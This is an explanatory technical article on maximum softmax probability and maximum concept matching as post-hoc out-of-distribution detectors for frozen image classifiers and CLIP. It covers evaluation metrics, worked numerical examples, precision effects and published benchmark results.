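# Maximum softmax probability and maximum concept matching as out-of-distribution detectors for frozen image models

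## What is an out-of-distribution image, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine learning model cannot handle. For an image classifier, the typical case is a photograph of an object outside its list of classes. Two of the simplest detection methods use a single number from the output of an unmodified model. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability that a trained classifier assigns to an image. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies the same idea to models that compare images with text, and it needs only the names of the classes. Researchers use both as baselines that they expect a new method to beat.

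Suppose a classifier knows three classes, bird, cat and car, and receives a photograph of a tree. It computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class, say 2 for bird, 1 for cat and 0 for car. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, with no share for "none of these", so the classifier labels the tree a bird. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced MCM, uses the same mistake as its opening illustration. The mistake follows from assuming that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution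 Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption.

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the task lists, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. For example, CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, so an apple or a mountain is OOD for a classifier trained on it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that even the field's founding papers had not defined the term mathematically, and supplied a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if almost all of its probability mass lies where the reference has almost none. The definition covers images and labels jointly. A car is OOD for an animal dataset because a car with the label "car" almost never occurs there.

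Related fields study nearly the same problem under other names. In open-set recognition, as Salehi and colleagues describe it, researchers train a model on some of a dataset's classes and test it on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case, with a single known class. Anomaly detection usually also allows for a few abnormal samples in the training data.

### What a post-hoc detector does

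A frozen model is a trained model whose weights nobody changes when adding the detector. A post-hoc detector computes a score S(x) for an image x from the outputs or internal features of such a model, and compares it with a threshold λ:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, accept x as ID and keep the model's class prediction;
- if S(x) < λ, flag x as OOD.

With MSP as the score and a threshold of 0.7, the detector would flag the tree as OOD because its top probability is 0.67. It would accept the tree as a bird if the threshold were 0.6. Some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, reverse the sign so that high scores mean OOD, which makes no practical difference.

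The alternative is to change the training, for instance by showing the model examples of outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists the practical advantages of post-hoc detection: it avoids costly retraining, preserves accuracy on the known classes, and needs no examples of the unknown, which are by definition unavailable before deployment.

### Changes of class and changes of look

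Test images can differ from training images in two ways. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a change that introduces new classes, so that the training and test labels don't overlap. Covariate shift changes how the images look but not how they relate to their labels. For the bird, cat and car classifier, a picture of a tree is a semantic shift, while a blurred photograph of a cat is a covariate shift. The blurred photograph is still ID under the definition above, because a person sorting the pictures would still call it a cat.

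The border between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles in general, in which case a picture of a cat is arguably an unusual animal rather than a new class. Formally, the cat is a new class because it isn't on the class list, but nothing in training required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

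Researchers also grade OOD images by difficulty, calling them near-OOD if they resemble the known classes, as a wolf resembles a dog, and far-OOD if they do not. For CIFAR-10, other everyday objects count as near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenery count as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues found that grading by content does not work for ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. They instead sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors performed on each. "Near-OOD" there means little more than "hard for the detectors of 2023", so using it to explain a detector's failure would be circular.

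The grading still has a large effect on results. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network and added two groups to the grading, "extreme" (such as handwritten digits) and "synthetic" (artificial images that probe specific weaknesses). The group the OOD images came from explained 34% of the variance in detection performance, more than the choice of detector, the choice of model or any combination of them.

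### New classes or any mistake

A detector can serve two purposes. New-class detection aims to flag images from unknown classes, for example to collect them and train the model on them later. Failure detection aims to flag every image that the model gets wrong, whatever the reason. Yang and colleagues point out that the meaning of ID depends on the purpose. In new-class detection, an image is ID if its class is on the class list, even if the model misclassifies it, whereas failure detection counts an image as ID only if the model classifies it correctly.

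The two tasks conflict when the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "bird". A perfect new-class detector accepts the image because cat is on the list, while a perfect failure detector flags it because the label is wrong. Both detectors would flag the tree and accept a cat that the classifier labels "cat".

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established MSP as a baseline. It treated detecting misclassified examples and detecting out-of-distribution examples as related problems, and tested MSP on both. Later work mostly evaluated them separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for judging a system on both together, because a deployed classifier receives difficult images of known classes mixed in with images of unknown classes.

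### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure here. If 990 of 1,000 images are ID, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate but misses all 10 out-of-distribution images. Accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold, which should not affect a comparison of scores.

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 50% for chance performance and 100% for perfect separation.

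Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.3. There are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than both OOD images, so those six pairs are in the right order. The ID image at 0.4 scores higher than the OOD image at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

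Now suppose that the image at 0.4 is the cat labelled "bird". In failure detection, it is an image to flag. The scores to accept are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the scores to flag are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and all nine pairs are in the right order. With the same images and scores, the detector's AUROC is 87.5% for out-of-distribution detection and 100% for failure detection.

Real detectors show the same split. Krumpl and colleagues report that MSP separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but misclassified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only 67.70%. Its AUROC for telling correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones is 84.75%. MSP is thus fairly good at finding errors, and for that reason it confuses misclassified ID images with OOD images. GRAM, a detector that uses feature statistics from many layers of the network, has an AUROC of about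 89.7% against OOD images whether or not the model classified the ID images correctly, but its AUROC for finding errors among ID images is 50.03%, which is about chance level.

The choice of task can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Yang and colleagues compared MSP with the largest raw logit, averaging over 13 networks. The raw logit scored higher than MSP in new-class detection (80.5% against 79.8%) but lower in failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%). The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically, but the raw logit placed misclassified ID images higher, which improves results in new-class detection and worsens them in failure detection.

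Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common OOD images are. One group has to count as "positive". Precision is then the share of images marked positive that really are, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector finds. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive image. In the six-image case with ID as positive, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/5, so the AUPR is 95%. With OOD as positive, the ranking starts from the lowest score and the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AUPR is 83%. A random detector would get roughly the share of positives, which is 67% for ID and 33% for OOD, so the 83% is the larger gain over chance. Because the choice of positive group changes the result and conventions differ, papers have to state which one they use. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical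 imaging benchmarks, reports the harmonic mean of both versions in its main results.

AUPR also depends on the share of test images that are OOD. If each of the two OOD images is replaced with ten copies of itself, the AUROC stays at 87.5%, but the AUPR with ID as positive falls from 95% to 82%. A benchmark AUPR therefore does not carry over to a deployment with a different share of OOD images, and nobody knows that share in advance.

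FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, measures a detector at a single threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts, so lower is better. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four. The threshold drops to 0.4, the OOD image at 0.6 is accepted, and FPR95 is 50%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) warns of a second convention, which sets the threshold so that 95% of OOD images are rejected and measures the share of ID images rejected with them. The same six scores then give 25%.

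A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a bad FPR95. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured MSP on a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with photographs of unlisted plants as the OOD images. The AUROC was 87.59%, almost the same as in the six-image case, but the detector accepted 63.69% of the plants at the 95% setting. Enough ID images had low scores that accepting 95% of them required a threshold below the scores of most of the plants.

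### Classifying from class names with CLIP

MSP needs a classifier trained for the task, whereas MCM uses a vision-language model, which maps images and text into one space where matching pairs lie close together. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each text. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs while lowering that of the N² − N false pairs, which number over a billion at CLIP's batch size of 32,768.

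CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training pictures from the task. The user puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a cat." The text network turns the phrases into vectors, and the model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase. It then divides the similarities by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax. A larger temperature makes the result flatter. The best version in 2021 classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Class names alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the construction machine.

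The final softmax runs over only the listed names, so CLIP also has to label the tree a bird if "tree" is not among them, even though its training data surely contained many trees. Ming and colleagues therefore define an OOD image for models like CLIP as one that belongs to none of the listed classes, whether or not the training data contained similar images.

### The usual test material

Most large-scale experiments take their ID images from ImageNet-1k. Huang and Li assembled four OOD sets from concepts they judged absent from ImageNet-1k, and Ming and colleagues later reused these sets to evaluate MCM.

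- ImageNet-1k covers 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and its validation images serve as the ID test set, although *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) identifies 655 OOD images among them.
- iNaturalist contributes 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants.
- SUN contributes 10,000 pictures of scenes from 50 nature-related classes, such as forest and iceberg.
- Places, a second collection of scenes, contributes 10,000 pictures from 50 classes.
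- Textures contributes all of its 5,640 images of surface patterns.
- OpenOOD v1.5 uses SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

OpenOOD v1.5 also sets aside images for tuning, because some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. Its "full-spectrum" version adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID set, and a detector should accept them. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k then falls by more than 10%, because they tend to flag a known object in an unfamiliar style as a new class.

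## How does maximum softmax probability work?

Maximum softmax probability uses only numbers that a classifier already computes when it labels an image. If the logits for the K known classes are z₁, z₂, …, z_K, the softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)],

and the score is the largest of these probabilities, MSP(x) = max p_k. The procedure has four steps:

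1. Run the image through the network once to get the K logits.
2. Apply the softmax.
3. Take the largest probability. Its class is the prediction and its value is the score.
4. Compare the score with the threshold λ to accept or flag the image.

Setting the threshold requires only ID images. FPR95, for example, uses the threshold that accepts 95% of them. A threshold that suits one classifier may be useless for another, partly because the score's range depends on the number of classes. The largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot be below 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 0.1% for a thousand.

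The idea of refusing to classify doubtful inputs is much older than deep learning. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces it to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

### Only the gaps between logits count

Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the largest share is 148.4/158.5, so the score is 0.936. Now add 3 to every logit, giving 8, 5 and 4. Each exponential grows by the same factor, e³ ≈ 20.1, which cancels in the division, and the score is still 0.936. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential shows why this always happens:

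MSP = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−gap)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one, and each gap is the distance from the top logit down to that class's logit. Both sets of logits have gaps of 3 and 4, so both give 1/(1 + 0.050 + 0.018) = 0.936.

Multiplying the logits changes the score because it changes the gaps between them. Doubling logits of 5, 2 and 1 raises the score to 0.997, and halving them, which is the same as using a temperature of 2, lowers it to 0.736.

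Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and software uses this property, called shift invariance, to avoid overflow. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) explain in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* that the exponential of a number above 88.7 is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and that the limit in the standard 16-bit format is only 11.0. Programs therefore subtract the largest logit from all of them first, so that no exponential exceeds 1.

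MSP does not reflect how high the logits are overall, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies as a weakness of softmax scores in general. Logits of 0, −3 and −4 score 0.936, the same as logits of 5, 2 and 1, even though the response to the best class is much weaker.

### Why a poor probability can still rank images well

Suppose a classifier gives most known images a top probability of 99% and most unfamiliar ones 91%. The 91% is far too high, since none of the unfamiliar images belongs to the predicted class, but a threshold of 95% still separates most of the two groups. In a calibrated classifier, 91% of the predictions made with 91% confidence are correct. A detector can have a high AUROC without being calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

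Better calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking of images by score. Rabanser and Papernot point out that applying the same increasing function to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the detector accepts the same images at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling can change the ranking because it acts on the logits before the softmax. Take one image with logits 10, 9 and 0 and another with logits 2, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1 they score 0.73 and 0.79, so the second ranks higher. At a temperature of 4 they score 0.54 and 0.45, so the first ranks higher. The first image has one logit close to its highest and one far below it, and a high temperature gives more weight to the distant one. With only two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits.

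Temperature seems to have a modest effect on ranking. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but did little to change how well the networks ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of 523 ImageNet classifiers. The classifier with the best ranking was not always the best calibrated.

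*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers an explanation for why unfamiliar images should score lower, based on the network's last layer. That layer has one weight vector per class and computes each class's logit as the dot product of its weight vector and the image's feature vector. The top logit stands out more when the features are strong (the feature vector is long) and when they occur in a familiar combination (it points the same way as one of the weight vectors). An unfamiliar image usually contains few of the features that the network learned to extract, and rarely in the usual combination.

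Under some strong simplifying assumptions, such as evenly spread class vectors, Pearce and colleagues reduce this to

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + c))),

where s is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class vector. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 0.9, the score is 0.9996. Halving the strength to s = 5 gives 0.946, and lowering the familiarity to c = 0.5 as well gives 0.70. All three values look confident, but they are in the right order.

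Pearce and colleagues also ran a brute-force check. They trained a network on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it about 100 million random pixel patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained digit-like features.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a compatible pattern on eight datasets. As test data moved further from the training data, for instance through added noise or rotation, the features in the later layers became weaker and the predictions drifted towards a constant. For a classifier, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training data, which usually means a flat distribution and a low MSP. Most of their tests changed how the inputs looked rather than their classes, so they are indirect evidence for new-class detection. They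 also found exceptions, including images manipulated to fool the network, and Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that multiplying an input by a large enough number can make a common type of network arbitrarily confident. Trained networks therefore tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, but this is not guaranteed.

### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the baseline on empirical grounds, without such an explanation. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showed it images of random Gaussian noise. The network gave its predicted digit a mean probability of 91% on these images. Yet MSP distinguished digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher.

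They repeated the test on images, text and speech, with a different network for each task. A selection of the results:

| Known data | Unfamiliar data | Mean top probability on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
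| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The mean probability on unfamiliar data is a poor guide to how well detection works. On Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave a mean probability of 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier makes about four times as many errors on its own test images and presumably gives them lower probabilities, so their probabilities overlap more with those for the noise.

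The weblog result is the weakest, and it tests something different from new-class detection. The network labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and these are the same in weblogs as in newspapers. The style changed, but not by much, and Hendrycks and Gimpel call the weblogs "atypically close to the training distribution". A new-class detector should accept these words under the class-list definition. The newsgroup test is closer to the usual problem because its five held-out topics were new classes, and its AUROC was 75%.

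In the speech experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the logit for the "blank" symbol before applying the softmax. The speech recogniser predicted this symbol with high confidence at most moments, whatever the sound, so it would have dominated the score. With the blank logit removed, MSP separated clean speech from speech with background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. The noise also more than doubled the recogniser's errors.

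A second speech network was far more robust to noise, misclassifying 29.69% of the clean speech frames and an average of 30.43% of the distorted ones. Its average AUROC over the noise types and Chinese speech was only 80%. MSP detects a change in the input only to the extent that the change lowers the classifier's confidence.

To show that a network contains more information than this, Hendrycks and Gimpel built an abnormality module. They attached a decoder to the classifier and trained it to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze those parts and trained a few more layers to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. The module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on the second speech network and from 93% to 100% on MNIST. It did better in every comparison in these two experiments, although the paper's introduction describes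 it more cautiously as better on "some (but not all) tasks". Unlike MSP, it requires extra training and artificial abnormal examples. The training distortions can also resemble the test examples, as on MNIST, where both included Gaussian noise. The speech module, however, was tested on real-world noises that it never saw in training.

### Why it became the standard comparison

MSP works with any classifier that ends in a softmax. It needs no further training, stored training data or OOD examples. The only setting to tune is the threshold, and AUROC can be computed without choosing one. Two researchers who apply MSP to the same network should therefore get the same result, which is useful in a baseline.

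MSP also needs almost no extra computation or storage. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) compares several detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. MSP added less than 0.0001% to the computation of one forward pass and stored nothing. ODIN, which slightly alters each image before scoring it, added 300%. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each image with the stored features of the training set, added 64% and took up about 10.5 gigabytes. The differences in running time can be smaller. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), nearest-neighbour detection took 4% to 26% longer than a simple score computed from the logits, while MSP was slightly faster than that score.

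Hendrycks and Gimpel also asked later researchers to compare any new detector with the softmax probabilities of the same classifier. They recommended choosing new networks and datasets rather than copying their exact ones, since "machine learning systems evolve". Researchers could therefore apply the baseline to larger networks and to ImageNet without it becoming outdated.

Many later methods also kept the score. Salehi and colleagues list eight notable OOD methods that followed MSP, and three of them still use the maximum softmax probability as the final score. ODIN computes it at a higher temperature and on altered images, and the other two change how the classifier is trained. Ten years after MSP was introduced, *VOLTA* (2026) describes it as the simplest and most widely used baseline, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists it first among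 its comparison methods.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found no published method that beat the MSP baseline at failure detection across a realistic range of failures. In a small test on one CIFAR-10 network, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured an AUROC of 92.3% for MSP in finding misclassified images, against 82.2% for a score based on distances between features.

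### Rounding errors and ties

If the score is computed carelessly, rounding can erase differences between images. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum in the gap formula, 1 + exp(−gap) + …, rounds to exactly 1 once the exponentials total less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When only one rival class contributes noticeably to the sum, this happens once the gap exceeds 16.6. Images with gaps of 17 and 20 then both score exactly 1, although the rival class has only a twentieth as much probability in the second image.

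The rounding limits Blanchard and colleagues list for other number formats imply a critical gap of 7.6 for standard 16-bit numbers, 5.5 for bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in machine learning) and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. AUROC counts a tie as half, so each correctly ordered pair that rounding turns into a tie loses half its value.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when MSP got worse after they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They found that the usual 32 bits were not always enough either. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for telling correct from incorrect predictions, for a vision transformer (which divides the image into patches) and a convolutional network. BREEDS is a dataset built from ImageNet.

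| Classifier and data | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.30% | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 72.65% | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 91.98% | 93.73% | 93.73% |

At 32 bits, rounding affected 81.79% of the vision transformer's scores on CIFAR-10 but only 1.47% of the convolutional network's. The transformer was more accurate (98.76% against 94.35%) and more confident, so more of its scores were close to 1. The problem can therefore grow as classifiers improve. It also distorts comparisons, because scores computed from the raw logits avoid this rounding and so look better than they should against maximum softmax probability. However, Pearce and colleagues saw no loss from saturated scores with a ResNet-18, and an average loss of only 0.3 percentage points with a fine-tuned EfficientNet.

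Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Conversion preserves the order that exact arithmetic would give, but a temperature can change it, as with the logits 10, 9, 0 and 2, 0, 0 above. Another option, based on the gap formula, is to leave out the 1 and rank images by the sum of the exponentials alone, with smaller sums counting as more confident. In exact arithmetic the order is the same, and less is lost to rounding because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

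Converting the final logits to 32 bits takes little computation, because there is only one number per class. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that rank documents by relevance. For one model running in bfloat16, the ranking measure could vary by 25.59 points depending on how the software ordered tied documents. Converting just the final logits reduced that variation to 1.13 points.

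The conversion cannot restore digits that the logits have already lost. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme case from Pythia-70M, a small language model whose logits have a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by 0.73. In exact arithmetic the large shared offset would not matter, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax. But near 1,061, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, so the top two logits often round to the same number before the softmax. The model's prediction loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68 in bfloat16, and fell back to 4.56 when the whole computation ran in 32 bits with the same 16-bit weights.

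## How does maximum concept matching work when only class names are given?

Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns CLIP's zero-shot classification into an OOD detector that needs only the names of the known classes. Ming and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Two earlier methods also used CLIP to detect OOD images, but both needed names for the unknown classes as well. One assumed the user could supply them, and the other used an extra text generator to produce them from each image.

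### From class names to a score

MCM follows CLIP's classification procedure and then keeps the largest softmax value:

1. Turn each class name into a prompt, originally "this is a photo of a ⟨name⟩", and run it through the text network. The output is the concept vector for that class.
2. Run the image through the image network and compute its cosine similarity sᵢ with each concept vector.
3. Divide the similarities by the temperature τ and apply the softmax.
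4. Take the largest value as the score and compare it with the threshold λ.

As a formula,

MCM(x) = max exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)],

where the maximum runs over the K names on the list. This is the MSP formula with sᵢ/τ in place of the logits. The main difference lies in where the class vectors come from. A linear probe, which is a single classification layer trained on CLIP's image vectors, also has one vector per class, but it learns them from labelled images. MCM gets them from the text network.

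The first step depends only on the list, so the user does it once. Each new image requires one pass through the image network and K similarity calculations. With the 512-number vectors of CLIP-B/16, the model in most of the 2022 experiments, a list of 1,000 names requires about half a million multiplications per image, far fewer than the image network itself performs.

What counts as ID depends on the user's list of class names, not on CLIP's training data. If the user adds "tree" to a list of "bird", "cat" and "car", a photograph of a tree changes from OOD to ID without retraining. Setting the threshold still requires some images of the known classes, but they don't need labels.

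### An example with 100 classes

Suppose the list has 100 names. A photograph of a listed object has a similarity of 0.30 with its own class name and 0.20 with each of the other 99. A photograph of an unlisted object has a similarity of 0.23 with its best match and 0.20 with the rest. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of 0.30, 0.23 and 0.20 are 1.350, 1.259 and 1.221, so the scores are

- listed object: 1.350 / (1.350 + 99 × 1.221) = 0.01104;
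- unlisted object: 1.259 / (1.259 + 99 × 1.221) = 0.01030.

At a temperature of 0.01, the similarities become 30, 23 and 20 before the softmax. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.03 grow to 10 and 3, and the scores change completely:

| Image | Best similarity | Other 99 | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed object | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01104 | 0.996 |
| Unlisted object | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.01030 | 0.169 |

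The photograph of the listed object scores higher at both temperatures, and only the order matters for detection. Neither 0.996 nor 0.01104 is trustworthy as a probability. A score of 1.1% is normal for MCM at a temperature of 1, although it would be alarmingly low for a class probability. With 100 names, the score cannot fall below 1%, and it could not exceed 6.9% even if the image had a similarity of 1 with one name and −1 with all the others. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images at about 0.011, which would separate the two photographs in the table.

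As with MSP, the threshold depends on the number of classes. With the same similarities and 1,000 names, the two scores at a temperature of 1 are 0.00110 and 0.00103. A threshold of 0.011 would then flag every possible image, so the user has to choose a new threshold after changing the list of names. The narrow range also makes low-precision arithmetic risky. Bfloat16 can represent only about a dozen values between 0.01030 and 0.01104, so many images would get the same score.

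As with MSP, temperature can change how images rank, for example when several names fit the same object. Suppose a list of 100 names includes both "laptop" and "notebook computer", and a photograph of a laptop has a similarity of 0.30 with each of these and 0.20 with the rest. Another photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with one name and 0.20 with the other 99. The laptop photograph scores higher at a temperature of 1 (0.01103 against 0.01061) but lower at 0.01 (0.499 against 0.803). Its score is lower at 0.01 because it matches two known classes, although either match is a good reason to accept it.

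MCM's original default temperature is 1, while CLIP's own classification uses a learned value of 0.01. Later papers differ in which temperature they use and what they call the result, so published "MCM" figures are not always for the same score. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* computes MCM at 0.01. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025), which combines several classifiers, uses "MCM" for the version at 1 and calls the version at 0.01 "MSP" applied to zero-shot CLIP.

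### Choosing the prompts

The wording of a prompt changes its concept vector and therefore the score of every image. One remedy, called prompt ensembling, is to write several prompts per class and average their vectors. Ming and colleagues used five templates: "a photo of a ⟨name⟩", "a blurry photo of a ⟨name⟩", "a photo of many ⟨name⟩", "a photo of the large ⟨name⟩" and "a photo of the small ⟨name⟩". With CLIP-L/14, a larger model than CLIP-B/16, and ImageNet-1k as the known classes, this lowered the average FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23%. A set of 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet classification did slightly worse than these five. Averaging adds no computation per image because the user can do it in advance. It has become common practice, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for example, averages over eight templates.

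The wording of the class names also matters. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that research on zero-shot detection usually takes its ImageNet names from OpenAI's CLIP repository, where they were rewritten to suit the model. For example, "vault" became "vaulted or arched ceiling". They report that the choice between raw and rewritten names has a "non-negligible impact on zero-shot performance", so a user who copies labels straight from a database may get worse results than the published ones.

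*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this sensitivity more systematically by replacing the prompts for the known classes with synonyms, paraphrases and sentences with a different structure. The further the new prompts were from the originals in CLIP's text space, the more the AUROC tended to fall. The correlation was moderate, at about −0.42, so distance accounts for roughly 18% of the variation. Blurring the images or adding Gaussian noise had little effect. The score used was a variant of MCM that added phrases such as "an unrelated object" to the denominator, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to plain MCM.

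A single word in the template can also change the results. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), another zero-shot method, performed fairly consistently across many templates and best with "the nice ⟨name⟩". Adding "cropped" to that template made detection noticeably worse, while adding "complete" improved it. The paper's explanation is that the method's image processing keeps the whole object in ID images, whereas OOD images often contain only parts of objects and so match "cropped" better. The effect may therefore be specific to that detector. Choosing a template by its detection performance also requires OOD images, which MCM users are assumed not to have.

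### The 2022 experiments

Ming and colleagues tested MCM with eight lists of known classes and the four OOD sets that Huang and Li had assembled from plants, scenes and textures. They used the same CLIP-B/16 model each time and changed only the class names. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets.

| Known classes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars (car models) | 0.08% | 99.89% |
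| ImageNet-10 (10 mixed classes) | 0.33% | 99.78% |
| Oxford-Pet (37 kinds of pet) | 1.70% | 99.62% |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 1.86% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-20 (20 mixed classes) | 2.60% | 99.32% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 7.09% | 98.66% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 mixed classes) | 32.58% | 94.48% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 mixed classes) | 42.74% | 90.77% |

The result for cars is nearly perfect, but the task was easy because plants, landscapes and surface patterns have little in common with cars. None of the OOD sets was built to contain unlisted car models. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the weaker results lower in the table, since 200 bird species gave a much lower FPR95 than 100 mixed classes. A varied list of classes probably gives an unfamiliar image more chances to resemble one of them.

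On ImageNet-1k, MCM accepted 30.91% of the iNaturalist plants, 37.59% of the SUN scenes, 44.69% of the Places scenes and 57.77% of the textures. Using CLIP-L/14 reduced the average from 42.74% to 38.17%, but slightly raised the rate for textures, to 59.88%. A CLIP model with a convolutional image network similar in size to CLIP-B/16 averaged 45.27%, so MCM does not depend on the vision transformer.

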